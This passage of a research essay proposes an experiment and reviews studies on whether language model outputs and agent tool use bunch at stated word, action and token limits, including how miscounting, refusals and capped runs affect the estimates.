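| None | 1 | To sample the counterfactual distribution |
| A sentence unrelated to length | 1 | To find the effect of adding any sentence |
| "Exactly 500 words" | 1 | To find how closely the model can hit a number |
| "At least" 300, 487, 500 or 800 words | 4 | To test floors |
| "At most" 300, 487, 500 or 800 words | 4 | To test caps |

With this range of questions, a floor of 500 words is binding for some tasks and slack for others. But on the contested questions that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used, none of the eight models averaged more than 441 words without a limit, so a 500-word floor would have been binding for most answers and left few for the pull test.

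The exact target shows how a model's answers are distributed when it is aiming for 500 words, which makes it a useful comparison for the floor and helps to set the width of the window. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and the models missed by an average of 0.71 words. Errors at 500 words are likely to be much larger, and a window narrower than a model's usual error would miss much of the bunching. A model aiming for 500 will also sometimes fall just short, so the researcher should include answers between 460 and 499 words.

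Researchers should choose the window and the smallest effect that would matter before seeing the results. In an experiment on coding agents, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) set the smallest effect that would matter at 10 percentage points in advance (*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*). If the interval around the estimated effect lies entirely within that distance of zero, it is evidence that any effect is small, whereas a wide interval around zero shows very little. If 6 percent of control answers fall in the window, an experiment needs about 480 independent answers per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 11 percent, and about 2,550 for a rise to 8 percent.

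#### Odd numbers and moving thresholds

A cluster at 500 words might reflect a general preference for round lengths. If the control arm has the same cluster, the subtraction removes it. But mentioning length at all could make a model favour round numbers, and the control arm wouldn't show that effect. Varying the threshold between arms would show whether the cluster moves with the threshold or stays at round numbers.

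Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, used moving thresholds to study public purchasing in Colombia. Public bodies there can use a faster, less competitive procedure for purchases below a certain value. This limit depends on the body's budget and rises every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers stay the same. Just below the limit for small purchases, they found 49,631 more purchases than a smooth distribution would contain. The excess moved with the limit each year, and they found none when they tested the previous year's limit.

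In the proposed experiment, if the floor causes the pile, the pile should move from 500 to 487 words when the floor does. These floors are only 13 words apart, so the comparison works only for a model that controls its length closely. For other models, the floors of 300 and 800 provide a coarser test. Floors that are further apart but not round numbers, such as 313 and 787, would be better still.

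If there is no control arm, as in the records of a system already in use, a change in the threshold can provide a reference distribution like the one in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024). For example, if a company raised its minimum answer length from 300 words to 500, the earlier answers could show what lengths to expect around 500 words without the new minimum, but only if the old minimum hadn't affected answers of that length.

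#### Neutral sentences and wording

An instruction about length also makes the prompt longer, which can itself affect the results. Nabi and colleagues found that agents' success rate changed when the prompt included an unrelated sentence saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. They note that the mention of an evaluation might have caused the change, and suggest testing several neutral sentences. For length, the main comparison should be between the prompt with the floor and the prompt with the neutral sentence, with the unaltered prompt as a further reference.

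The instructions should also differ as little as possible apart from "at least", "at most" and "exactly". Zhan and colleagues found that nine models gave the requested number of words 54.9 percent of the time when the prompt began "Answer using exactly", but only 36.7 percent of the time with a sentence that put the number at the end. If the "at least" and "at most" instructions had different sentence structures, the structure could cause a difference in their results.

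Results should be reported separately for each model, because an average across models may not describe any of them. In the same study, the wording "Avoid using any number of words other than N" reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 54.7 to 4.7 percent, but Claude Opus 4.8's only from 82.3 to 79.0 percent.

#### The cost of clustering

A quality score would show whether clustering makes answers worse. One option is to measure the share of a fixed list of arguments that each answer covers, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did. A grader's overall impression is less suitable, since a grader who likes long answers would rate any shortened answer as worse.

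The fair comparison is between the two arms' average scores on the same tasks, especially those where the threshold is slack. Comparing clustered answers with the other answers in the treated arm would be misleading, because simple subjects might both get short answers and be easy to cover. A similar problem arises in the Colombian study, where purchases that bunched below the limit for open tenders attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for those just above it. Buyers chose which purchases to keep below the limit, so the contracts may have differed in other ways.

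#### Agents

For agents, the thresholds would apply to searches or other tool calls. The experiment should separate the number in the prompt from any limit that the software enforces, because bunching at a stated but unenforced limit must come from the agent's own decisions. Nabi and colleagues separated the two for token budgets. Their agents had no budget, a budget stated in the prompt but not enforced, or an enforced budget. When the budget was enforced, the prompt stated it, included a neutral sentence instead, or did neither. Each arm used the same 136 tasks and the same four random seeds.

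### Small counts, cut-off runs and word counters

Counts of examples or searches are too small for a wide window around the threshold. For an instruction to give "at least three examples", the excess is the share of answers with exactly three, minus the same share in the control arm. If most answers would have contained three examples anyway, even a very precise measurement of the cluster reveals little about the instruction's effect, a problem that *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* examines for taxes. Compliance also produces sharper clusters when counts are small, because an answer with two examples needs only one more to meet the floor, and a fourth would double its original number. Only answers that would have had four or more are informative, because they already meet the floor. Trying floors of three, four, five and six would show whether the most common count follows the threshold.

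If none of 100 runs in either arm stops at exactly 12 searches, both the usual formula and the bootstrap give a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* recommends exact binomial intervals for such rare outcomes. With no cases in 100 independent runs, the true share could still be as high as 3.6 percent.

The researcher should also record why each run ended. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a quarter of the runs without a budget reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, so even the control arm was partly capped. Deleting such runs would remove the longest outputs, probably more from one arm than from the other. It is better to keep them and record their length as at least the limit. Capped runs distort averages, but they don't affect the excess mass if the limit is far above the window, because they would be above the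 window with or without the cap.

Missing answers can also unbalance the arms. In the study by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused one question at five of the six length settings and answered it at the other. Researchers should therefore record refusals as a separate outcome rather than drop them from the data. Zhan and colleagues had to exclude two Gemini models from their main comparisons because the saved answers were only about three words long, even when the prompt asked for 12. They hadn't kept the full responses or the reasons the runs ended, so they couldn't tell whether the models or the software that saved the answers had caused the problem.

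Word counters can also give different results for the same text. Zhan and colleagues counted every string between spaces as a word. Under this rule, "well-known" is one word, and so is the dash at the start of each item in a list. An answer with 490 ordinary words and 20 such dashes would therefore meet a 500-word minimum, but it would fall short if the counter ignored punctuation. A researcher can easily repeat the analysis with several counters. If the bunching appears under all of them, its existence doesn't depend on the definition of a word, though its exact position might.

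### Alternatives to an elasticity

An elasticity relates a response to a known change in the tax rate, but the prompt "at least 500 words" has no equivalent rate. Training may have rewarded the model for meeting minimums, penalised it for length, or both, and companies rarely publish the details. As with Pakistan's notches, heavy bunching at 500 words could therefore reflect a strong incentive rather than a responsive model.

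Knowing the reward wouldn't necessarily solve this. *LARFT* (2026) describes a training method with a published reward for length,

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

where L is the length of the answer and c is the target. With a target of 500 words, an answer of 450 or 550 words earns 0.9. Each extra word adds 0.002 to the reward up to 500 words and subtracts 0.002 after that. This is a kink, but the elasticity formula uses the logarithm of the ratio between the slopes on either side, and a ratio of a positive number to a negative one has no such logarithm. The reward also applies only during training, whereas the experiment observes the finished model, which no longer receives it.

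Reporting results in units of words avoids these problems. Goff similarly proposes that tax researchers report the average response of people who bunch in the units of the outcome, such as dollars. For a model, a researcher can report the excess mass, the minimum share of answers pulled from the slack side, and the change in median length for each group of tasks.

Comparing the arms with different thresholds gives one more measure, the change in median length for each word added to the floor. Suppose that raising the floor from 300 to 500 words raises the median length on long tasks from 330 to 520 words. The ratio is then 190/200, or 0.95. If the model merely complied with the floor, the ratio would be zero, because nearly all answers to these tasks would be longer than 500 words without any floor.

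## Experiments on word limits and minimums

Researchers have already run parts of the experiment proposed above, though for other reasons. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan came closest, in a study of which arguments models keep when they have little space to answer contested questions. Eight models answered each of 28 questions five times under each cap (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words) and five times with no cap. Two models refused some questions, which left 6,645 answers. Every prompt asked for a ninth-grade reading level and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may suggest a length, but it does so equally with and without a cap.

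### Caps on short essays

The table shows the average length of each model's answers in words.

| Model | No cap | Cap of 50 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 150 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 96 | 142 | 190 | 732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 94 | 141 | 190 | 881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 88 | 120 | 146 | 612 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 92 | 133 | 168 | 587 |
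| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 43 | 86 | 126 | 163 | 571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 83 | 117 | 143 | 442 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 92 | 140 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 63 | 88 | 107 | 280 |

Every average word count was below its cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-4o averaged at least 90 percent of every cap up to 200 words, while Grok 4 averaged between 54 and 72 percent.

Seven of the models averaged more than 200 words without a cap, so the four shorter caps usually made them write less than they otherwise would have. Compliance alone could therefore explain an average of 190 words under the 200-word cap.

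Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 190 words still limits how spread out its answers can be. If none exceeded the 200-word cap, they fell short of it by 10 words on average, so at most a quarter can have fallen short by 40 words or more, and at least three quarters were longer than 160 words. The answers would then be clustered near the cap, but a binding cap would produce that cluster anyway.

The 1,000-word cap is more informative because the models' average answers were already shorter than that without a cap, yet every model wrote more when given one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 422 to 881 words, and that of Gemma 4 31B, which changed least, rose from 317 to 442. Raising the cap from 200 to 1,000 words added 691 words to Claude Sonnet 4.5's average, or 0.86 words for each extra word allowed. If the model had shortened its answers only when a cap required it, its average would have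 risen to about 422 words, or 0.29 words for each extra word allowed.

The experiment did not test a prompt with an unrelated extra sentence. However, merely mentioning a word limit is unlikely to explain why answers doubled in length under a 1,000-word cap, because Grok 4's answers shrank under a 200-word cap.

An upward pull on the average doesn't show whether answers bunch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 881 words could come from answers spread evenly between 781 and 981 words, with about 10 percent at 960 or more. It could also come from strong bunching, with three quarters of the answers at 980 words and the rest at 584.

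The 1,000-word cap lengthened the answers of six of the eight models by 39 to 88 percent on average, but those answers did not bunch just below 1,000 words. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted the answers from all six conditions by length, to compare how many arguments the models cover in the same amount of space, and these six models had no answers between 700 and 1,000 words. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3 wrote answers that long, so only they could have bunched at this cap.

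Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have released the responses, so anyone could test those two models with the estimator from the previous section. Each model has 140 answers with the cap and 140 without it. The window could run from 950 to 1,000 words. The margin of error would be wide because there are only 28 questions. If the excess varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the 95 percent interval would extend about 15 percentage points in each direction. That is precise enough to detect a pile containing three quarters of the answers, but not a small one.

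Under the 200-word cap, the average length of Grok 4's answers fell from 181 to 107 words, further than trimming the longest answers could plausibly have lowered it. This fits neither of the patterns expected at a slack threshold, which are no change and growth towards the number. If Grok 4's average rises in a straight line between the caps of 200 and 1,000, a cap of about 540 words would leave it at 181 words. The model may use a cap to judge the general scale of the answer and then write well below it. In that case, the cap strongly affects length without making answers bunch at the number.

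The longer answers covered somewhat more of the listed arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 49.0 percent on average in answers of 300 to 500 words and 57.4 percent in answers of 700 to 1,000 words. For Kimi K3, the figures were 43.8 and 48.9 percent. A user who sets a generous cap only as a precaution may therefore get an answer twice as long that makes a few more points.

### Positions within a range

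A word range has a minimum and a maximum, so where answers fall within it can suggest which number has more influence. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked models for critiques of 1,227 photographs in 50 to 150 words, then repeated the request with ranges of 30 to 60 and 20 to 45 words. They chose the narrower ranges to match human critiques, which had a mean length of 54 words and a median of 36. Each model wrote three critiques of every photograph.

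With the widest range, 50 to 150 words, no critique was too short, so every violation was a critique over 150 words. This is unsurprising, because the seven models that also wrote critiques without a range averaged between 240 and 381 words when given only a minimal instruction. If the models had shortened their critiques only as much as the limit required, the critiques would have been just below 150 words.

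The models that followed the range most reliably stopped earlier. GPT-5.5 averaged 116 words and never wrote more than 141. Gemma 4 31B averaged 121.5 and never wrote more than 142, so none of its 3,681 critiques fell in the last eight words of the range. The maximums, unlike the averages, rule out bunching right at the cap.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also tested Gemma 4 31B, so its behaviour under ranges can be compared with that under caps.

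| Instruction | Task | Average words | Percentage of the upper number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 45 words | Photo critique | 37.1 | 82 |
| 30 to 60 words | Photo critique | 49.4 | 82 |
| 50 to 150 words | Photo critique | 121.5 | 81 |
| No more than 50 words | Contested question | 41 | 82 |
| No more than 100 words | Contested question | 83 | 83 |
| No more than 150 words | Contested question | 117 | 78 |
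| No more than 200 words | Contested question | 143 | 72 |

In six of the seven rows, the model used roughly four fifths of the upper limit, and adding a minimum apparently made little difference. These rows cover one model on two tasks, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, used 79 percent of the upper limit for the two wider ranges but 90 percent for the narrowest. Still, the result shows that answer lengths can follow a limit closely while staying some distance below it, so a researcher who looked only at the last few words below the limit would miss this pattern.

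An average close to the upper limit can also suggest bunching where there is none. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 59.3 words when the range was 30 to 60 and 51.6 words when it was 20 to 45. It clearly broke the limit in the second case, so the 59.3 average may combine many critiques that were too long with many that were well inside the range.

The rest of the prompt also affects how long answers are. When Ghiasvand and colleagues added a list of aspects to cover, such as lighting and colour, five of the seven models wrote longer critiques with the same 50-to-150-word range. InternVL3-8B went from 129 words to 154, over the limit.

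Asking for three critiques in one response instead made each critique shorter on average. The prompt still allowed 50 to 150 words for each, but InternVL3-8B's average fell to 65 words, close to the minimum, and Gemma 4 31B's fell to 95. This prompt also omitted the instruction to act as an experienced photographer, which may account for some of the change. The models may also have a typical length for the whole response, which they divide among the parts. Gemma 4 31B's three critiques totaled about 284 words, compared with the 381 words it wrote for a single critique with no word range. If so, a per-item minimum that has no effect when the prompt asks for one item could start to affect length as the number of items grows.

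### Minimums

There is less evidence on minimums. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the largest test of them. They combined 360 tasks with ten lengths and three types of instruction, and gave all 10,800 resulting items to 26 models. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of these models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
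| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Exact targets were the hardest, with 23 of the 26 models scoring below 60. Most models did better on word limits than on minimums. Nineteen scored above 90 on limits, but only six did on minimums. A model can meet any limit by stopping early, but it has to write many pages to meet a minimum of 8,192 words.

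Any answer that meets a minimum gets full marks, so only answers that fall short lower a model's score for minimums. A model that met every minimum up to 1,024 words but wrote half the required length at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 would get full marks at seven lengths and about 8 points at each of the other three. Its average would be 72.5, close to GPT-4o's actual score of 72.6.

Models can't bunch at minimums too high for them to reach. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also asked for at least 32,768 words, or as much as the model's output limit allowed if that was lower. Only seven of the 26 models met this requirement even in the longest tenth of their outputs. Some outputs were short because the model refused the request or ended the text prematurely. These refusals and early endings became much more common above 4,096 words and, at 8,192 words, made up more than 10 percent of outputs on average.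 A test of bunching therefore needs minimums that the model can easily exceed, so that stopping near the number doesn't just reflect the model's limits.

Another experiment included minimums that models could easily meet. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small automated changes to questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" and recorded which changes brought a model's answer below 50 words. A language model then summarised the results as a list of good and bad strategies for each model tested.

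For OpenAI's o4-mini, the bad strategies include setting a minimum that isn't much higher than the length the model would write anyway. This is consistent with the model merely complying with the minimum. But such a minimum is a weak test of whether answers bunch at the number, because even a model that targeted the number would hardly have to change its answer.

The list for GPT-5 contains a more revealing example, a minimum of 40 words. If GPT-5 had treated that minimum as a target, many of its answers would have had between 40 and 49 words, and the experiment would have counted them as successes. Instead, the minimum is listed as a strategy that fails, with the explanation that it doesn't stop the model from writing more. This is some evidence that a low minimum doesn't strongly pull answer lengths down toward it.

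This evidence is weak, however. Kalibhat and colleagues don't report the distribution of answer lengths, and the machine-written lists don't always fit the experiment's definition of success. The list for o4-mini includes a high minimum as a way to make the model elaborate, even though lengthening the answer would have counted as a failure. The list for GPT-5-nano also repeats GPT-5's almost word for word, which makes it doubtful that each list reflects separate results.

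Neither experiment shows how far answers move when the minimum is well below their natural length, the case that would best distinguish compliance from bunching. A 1,000-word limit lengthened answers that were naturally shorter than that, but a minimum below the natural length wouldn't necessarily shorten them. Asking for at least 500 words also suggests that the user wants a longer answer, and a model may respond to that suggestion as well as to the number.

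### How miscounting blurs a pile

How tightly answers can cluster around a limit depends on how well a model can tell how much it has written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, three small models wrote 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. Each model then estimated the length of its own summaries. The errors grew as the summaries got longer, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. For the two Qwen3 models, better length estimates were associated with better control over length.

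In four examples published by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, models reported word counts that were too high for texts that fell short of a high target and too low for texts that exceeded a low one. A model that simply repeated the number in the instruction would make the same errors, so this result is ambiguous. The experiment with summaries is more convincing because the models estimated the length of finished texts in a separate step.

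Miscounting can hide bunching. Suppose a model aims for 520 words whenever the minimum is 500, and miscounting makes the lengths of its answers follow a normal distribution centred on 520. The table shows where those lengths would fall.

| Standard deviation of the error | Below 500 words | 500 to 539 words | 540 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 27 words | 23% | 54% | 23% |
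| 76 words | 40% | 21% | 40% |

The two larger errors are realistic for a small model. In the summary task, Qwen3-8B missed targets of 100 to 400 words by an average of 61 words, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 76 if the errors are normal and centred on the target. When software gave the model its word count after each sentence, the average miss fell to 21 words, or a standard deviation of about 27. The intended length is the same in every row of the table, but the share of answers in the window ranges from 95 to 21 percent.

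A model that often misses its target length might also leave a safety margin above the minimum. If its answer lengths had a standard deviation of 76 words, they would have to average 625 words for only 5 percent to fall below 500. Only about 8 percent of its answers would then have between 500 and 539 words, hardly more than the 6 percent in the control arm of the earlier example. A test using this window would find almost no bunching, even though the length of every answer depended on the minimum.

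With a cap, a safety margin would put the answer's length below the number, which could explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B stopped short of 150 words in their photo critiques. A margin that grows with the length of the text would also fit Gemma 4 31B's tendency to use about four fifths of the upper number. A safety margin is a less plausible explanation for Grok 4. If Grok 4 averaged 107 words only to keep 95 percent of its answers within a 200-word cap, the standard deviation of its answer lengths would have to be about 57 words, more than half the average length.

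Errors may also shift a pile as well as spread it out. A model that miscounts 1,500 words as 2,000 will stop well below a floor of 2,000. Errors also vary with language and input length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that most models tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese, and that 21 of the 26 models followed length instructions less accurately when the input was longer. A window that suits short English questions may therefore be in the wrong place for summaries of long documents.

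Better counting would make word counts bunch more tightly at a threshold even if models interpreted the instruction in the same way. The running count raised the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target from 6 to 47.5 percent. A model that can count its words with software might therefore bunch much more tightly than the same model without it. Researchers comparing two systems should check whether either has such a tool before concluding that one has a stronger tendency to target the threshold.

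Of the quantities tested in these experiments, sentence counts are the closest to counts of examples or list items. Asked for an exact number of sentences, from 5 to 30, Qwen3-8B wrote that number in 36 percent of its summaries without a running count and in 79 percent with one. Numbered lists should be even easier, because the numbering provides a running count. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to obscure bunching at three when an instruction asks for at least three examples. But the sentence targets were exact, so the results don't show whether a model that would normally give six examples would cut back to three.

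Meeting a length target more precisely can also make the writing worse. When Qwen3-8B answered general questions with a running token count, the share of answers within ten tokens of the target rose from 9 to 37 percent, but the average quality score from another language model fell from 7.83 to 6.78. Adding a worked example to the prompt brought the score back to 7.83 and raised the share of answers near the target to 69 percent.

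## Experiments on agents with budgets and quotas

An agent can count its tool calls because each one leaves an entry in the text it reads before its next action. It can't count its tokens this way unless the software reports them. This difference affects how closely an agent can follow each kind of limit. In the experiments so far, changing the stated limit on calls sometimes moved an agent's stopping point by exactly the same amount, while a stated limit on tokens had little visible effect.

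### Stated limits on actions

Zhang, Wan and colleagues came closest to measuring bunching directly, because they recorded the action on which each agent answered. In their most informative condition, the search tool always returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The table shows the results for 300 questions. The counts are calculated from published percentages, so the figure of 12 is approximate.

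| Model | Answers on the eighth action, limit of 8 enforced but not stated | Answers on the eighth action, limit of 8 stated | Median answering action, limit of 8 stated | Median answering action, limit of 16 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 131 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 170 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 119 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 12 | 6 | 7 |

The excess mass at the eighth action is the second column minus the first, divided by 300. It is 44 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 56 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 39 percent for Qwen3-8B, but only 2 percent for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also differs in the last two columns, because doubling the limit moved its median answer by only one action.

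These figures describe when the agents answered, not how much they searched. When the prompt didn't state the limit, Llama-3.1-8B answered only four of the 300 questions and averaged 7.9 tool calls before the harness stopped it. When the prompt stated the limit, the average fell only slightly, to 7.0, because the agent usually used its last action to answer.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that a cap can pull usage up toward it. Without a stated limit, the model answered 156 questions before its eighth action, half of them by the second action, so it needed fewer than eight actions on about half of all questions. With a stated limit of eight, it answered only 44 questions before the eighth action. At least 112 questions, or 37 percent of the total, were therefore answered later than before or not at all. Compliance can't explain this change, because the early answers were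 already within the limit. The average number of tool calls rose from 3.9 to 6.8.

The prompt that stated the limit also allowed the agent to answer from memory, warned that a missing answer would count as wrong, and showed the number of actions remaining. Permission alone doesn't explain the delay. After one or two useless results in a row, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34 percent of the time with the basic prompt, 32 percent with permission added, and 4 percent with the full budget prompt. The warning or the counter might still have contributed. But both were also present when the limit was 16, and the median answer moved to the sixteenth action, so the agent must have used the number to decide when to stop.

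Waiting for the deadline was sometimes reasonable, because searches were free and in some other conditions the tool began working again after a few failures. When it failed only once, stating the limit raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 16.0 to 40.7 percent, because the agent no longer gave up so early. Doubling the limit helped much less, raising the smaller models' success rates by less than two percentage points across the three conditions that Zhang, Wan and colleagues ran with both limits.

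The smaller models also waited to answer when searching lost them points. In another version, the prompt awarded one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points for each search or lookup, so seven calls would lose 0.35 points. When the tool failed throughout, between 53 and 86 percent of the smaller models' answers still came on the final action. Yet the extra searches weren't worth the points deducted. In a separate analysis, forcing these models to answer after five results that they had judged useless produced a correct answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time, and letting them continue did so even less often.

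The pattern also held when agents had to check whether a factual claim was true. A random guess had an even chance of being right on this task, so agents had less reason to keep using a broken tool. With a stated limit of eight actions, the smaller models still gave 69 to 96 percent of their answers on the last action.

Qwen3-32B searched less when it was told the limit. It averaged 7.6 tool calls and answered only 34 questions when the limit of eight was unstated, compared with 4.6 calls and 298 questions answered when it was stated. Doubling the limit raised the average to 6.7 calls, so the number still had some influence, but the agent usually answered long before reaching the limit. It is uncertain whether stronger models behave the same way, because Zhang, Wan and colleagues didn't run their two Claude models with the budget statement alone.

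### Search limits that the agent didn't know about

A second experiment seems to show an agent ignoring its limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. The table shows how many searches two Gemini models made under different limits.

| Model | Search limit | Average searches | Questions on which the agent reached the limit |
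|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues describe the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent as unaware of its remaining search budget. The software enforced the limit, and the agent stopped when it believed it had an answer or was stuck. More than tripling the limit added only half a search per question. The results therefore show how many searches the agent makes before stopping on its own, about 14, but they don't show how it responds to a number in its instructions.

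A limit of 30 stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 9% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on more than 40%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a running display of the budget, which they call Budget Tracker. After every tool result, it showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained, with an instruction to make the best use of them. For web questions, the prompt also recommended trying three to five searches at a time while at least 70 percent of the budget remained, and only one at a time once less than 30 percent remained. This advice makes it hard to isolate the effect of seeing the counts.

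| Task and model | Call limit | Average calls, no display | Average calls, display | Success, no display | Success, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 7.87 | 8.48 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
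| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The web figures count searches only. In every row, the display raised the success rate, but the number of calls changed much less.

The customer service tasks give the best test of a slack cap. Agents handled requests to a retailer by talking to a simulated customer and using the retailer's tools. When the agent was not shown the limit, raising it from 30 to 50 did not change the average number of tool calls, so a limit of 50 was slack on virtually every task. Showing the agent the limit of 50 raised its average from 6.59 to 6.82 calls, leaving more than 43 unused. The increase would have been far larger if the agent had treated the cap as a target.

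In the coding tasks, agents had to fix reported problems in real software projects. They averaged about 46 calls with a limit of 50, which suggests that many runs reached the limit. But the average was nearly the same with and without the display, so this is probably truncation by the software again. With the display, success rose by 18.6 percentage points even though the agents made no more calls, possibly because agents that can see the cut-off coming submit their fixes in time.

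### Stated limits on tokens

Nabi and colleagues tested token limits on a simple coding agent. The agent received a short Python function with a bug and proposed a corrected version. It was then told how many hidden tests its version had passed, but not which ones, and could make up to ten attempts in total. The full study included 5,835 runs, most using a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough to run without specialised chips.

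The main comparison used a limit of 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts, with 544 runs in each arm.

| Limit enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 609 |

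Enforcing the limit cut the success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about the limit lowered success by 2.8 points compared with giving it a neutral sentence (95 percent interval −6.2 to +0.7). The neutral sentence raised success by 7.2 points compared with adding no sentence. Agents told about the limit had a success rate 4.4 points higher than agents given no extra sentence, so stating the budget would have looked helpful without the neutral sentence as a control.

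Stating a tighter limit, with room for about one attempt, gave a similar result. Success fell by 4.2 points relative to the neutral sentence, with an interval from 0.2 to 8.1. Nabi and colleagues also tried telling the agent to plan its work within the budget, warning it that the run would end if it went over, and reporting the remaining tokens on every turn. Agents solved 58.0 percent of tasks with the running report, compared with 58.7 percent when the software inserted an irrelevant line instead. The report therefore did not help, although agents had little to plan with room for two attempts.

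The arms with an enforced limit can't show much about bunching. The harness started another attempt only if there was room for the conversation so far and a 512-token reply, so a run could end for lack of budget while its total was still well below 1,532. This helps explain why the averages were only about 40 percent of the limit.

The arm with a stated but unenforced limit is more relevant, since the agent was free to exceed it. Its average of 9,281 tokens is six times the stated budget, but 121 of the 544 runs reached the hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which distorts the average. If the harness stopped those runs slightly early, at about 38,000 tokens each, they would account for 91 percent of all the tokens, and the other 423 runs would average only about 1,070. The typical run may well have stayed within the stated budget.

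Many runs would have stayed within the limit even if the agent had not been told about it. When the harness enforced the limit without mentioning it, the agent still solved 53.5 percent of the tasks, so 1,532 tokens were enough for about half the runs. The limit did not constrain those runs, and a full distribution of their lengths would show whether stating the limit made them longer. Nabi and colleagues report only averages, but their archive includes the token records for every run, so this would be easy to check.

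The runs that reached the ceiling used more than 20 times the stated limit, so the limit didn't work as a cap for them. Stating the budget may have had a small effect, since 136 runs reached the ceiling when the prompt didn't mention a budget, compared with 121 when it did. However, the agents that saw the budget also solved about 16 more tasks, and a run that solves its task ends before the ceiling. The extra successes could therefore explain the difference even if no agent stopped because of the number. No arm combined the neutral sentence with unlimited tokens, so we can't tell whether an unrelated sentence would have had the same effect.

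The agent also had few ways to save tokens. It could write shorter replies, but apparently it could end an unsolved run only by sending three replies without code. The agents in the search experiment could answer at any time. Part of the contrast between the two experiments may therefore come from what the agents could do rather than from the difference between calls and tokens.

The results may not extend to stronger agents either. The main model was far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which often complete software projects that would take a person a day or more. The tasks were repairs to single functions, and an agent on a long project has many more chances to adjust how much of its budget it uses. A second, smaller model solved 11.1 percent of the tasks it tried without a limit and none of those it tried with a limit.

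### Counting calls and forecasting costs

To stay within a budget of ten searches, an agent has to count the searches it has used and estimate how many more the task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *BAGEN*, using five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to a certain point, and asked the model for a range that would cover the resources the task would still need. The model could also answer that the task had become impossible.

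The request included the amount spent so far, so the models didn't have to count. In all 20 combinations of five models and four tasks, they still underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been spent.

This optimism extended beyond tokens to money, time and storage space, which were the budgets in a task about running a warehouse. An agent may therefore know exactly how many calls it has left and still be wrong about whether they are enough. This could be another way that bunching arises, because an agent that always expects the next search to succeed will keep searching until its last permitted action, when it has to answer.

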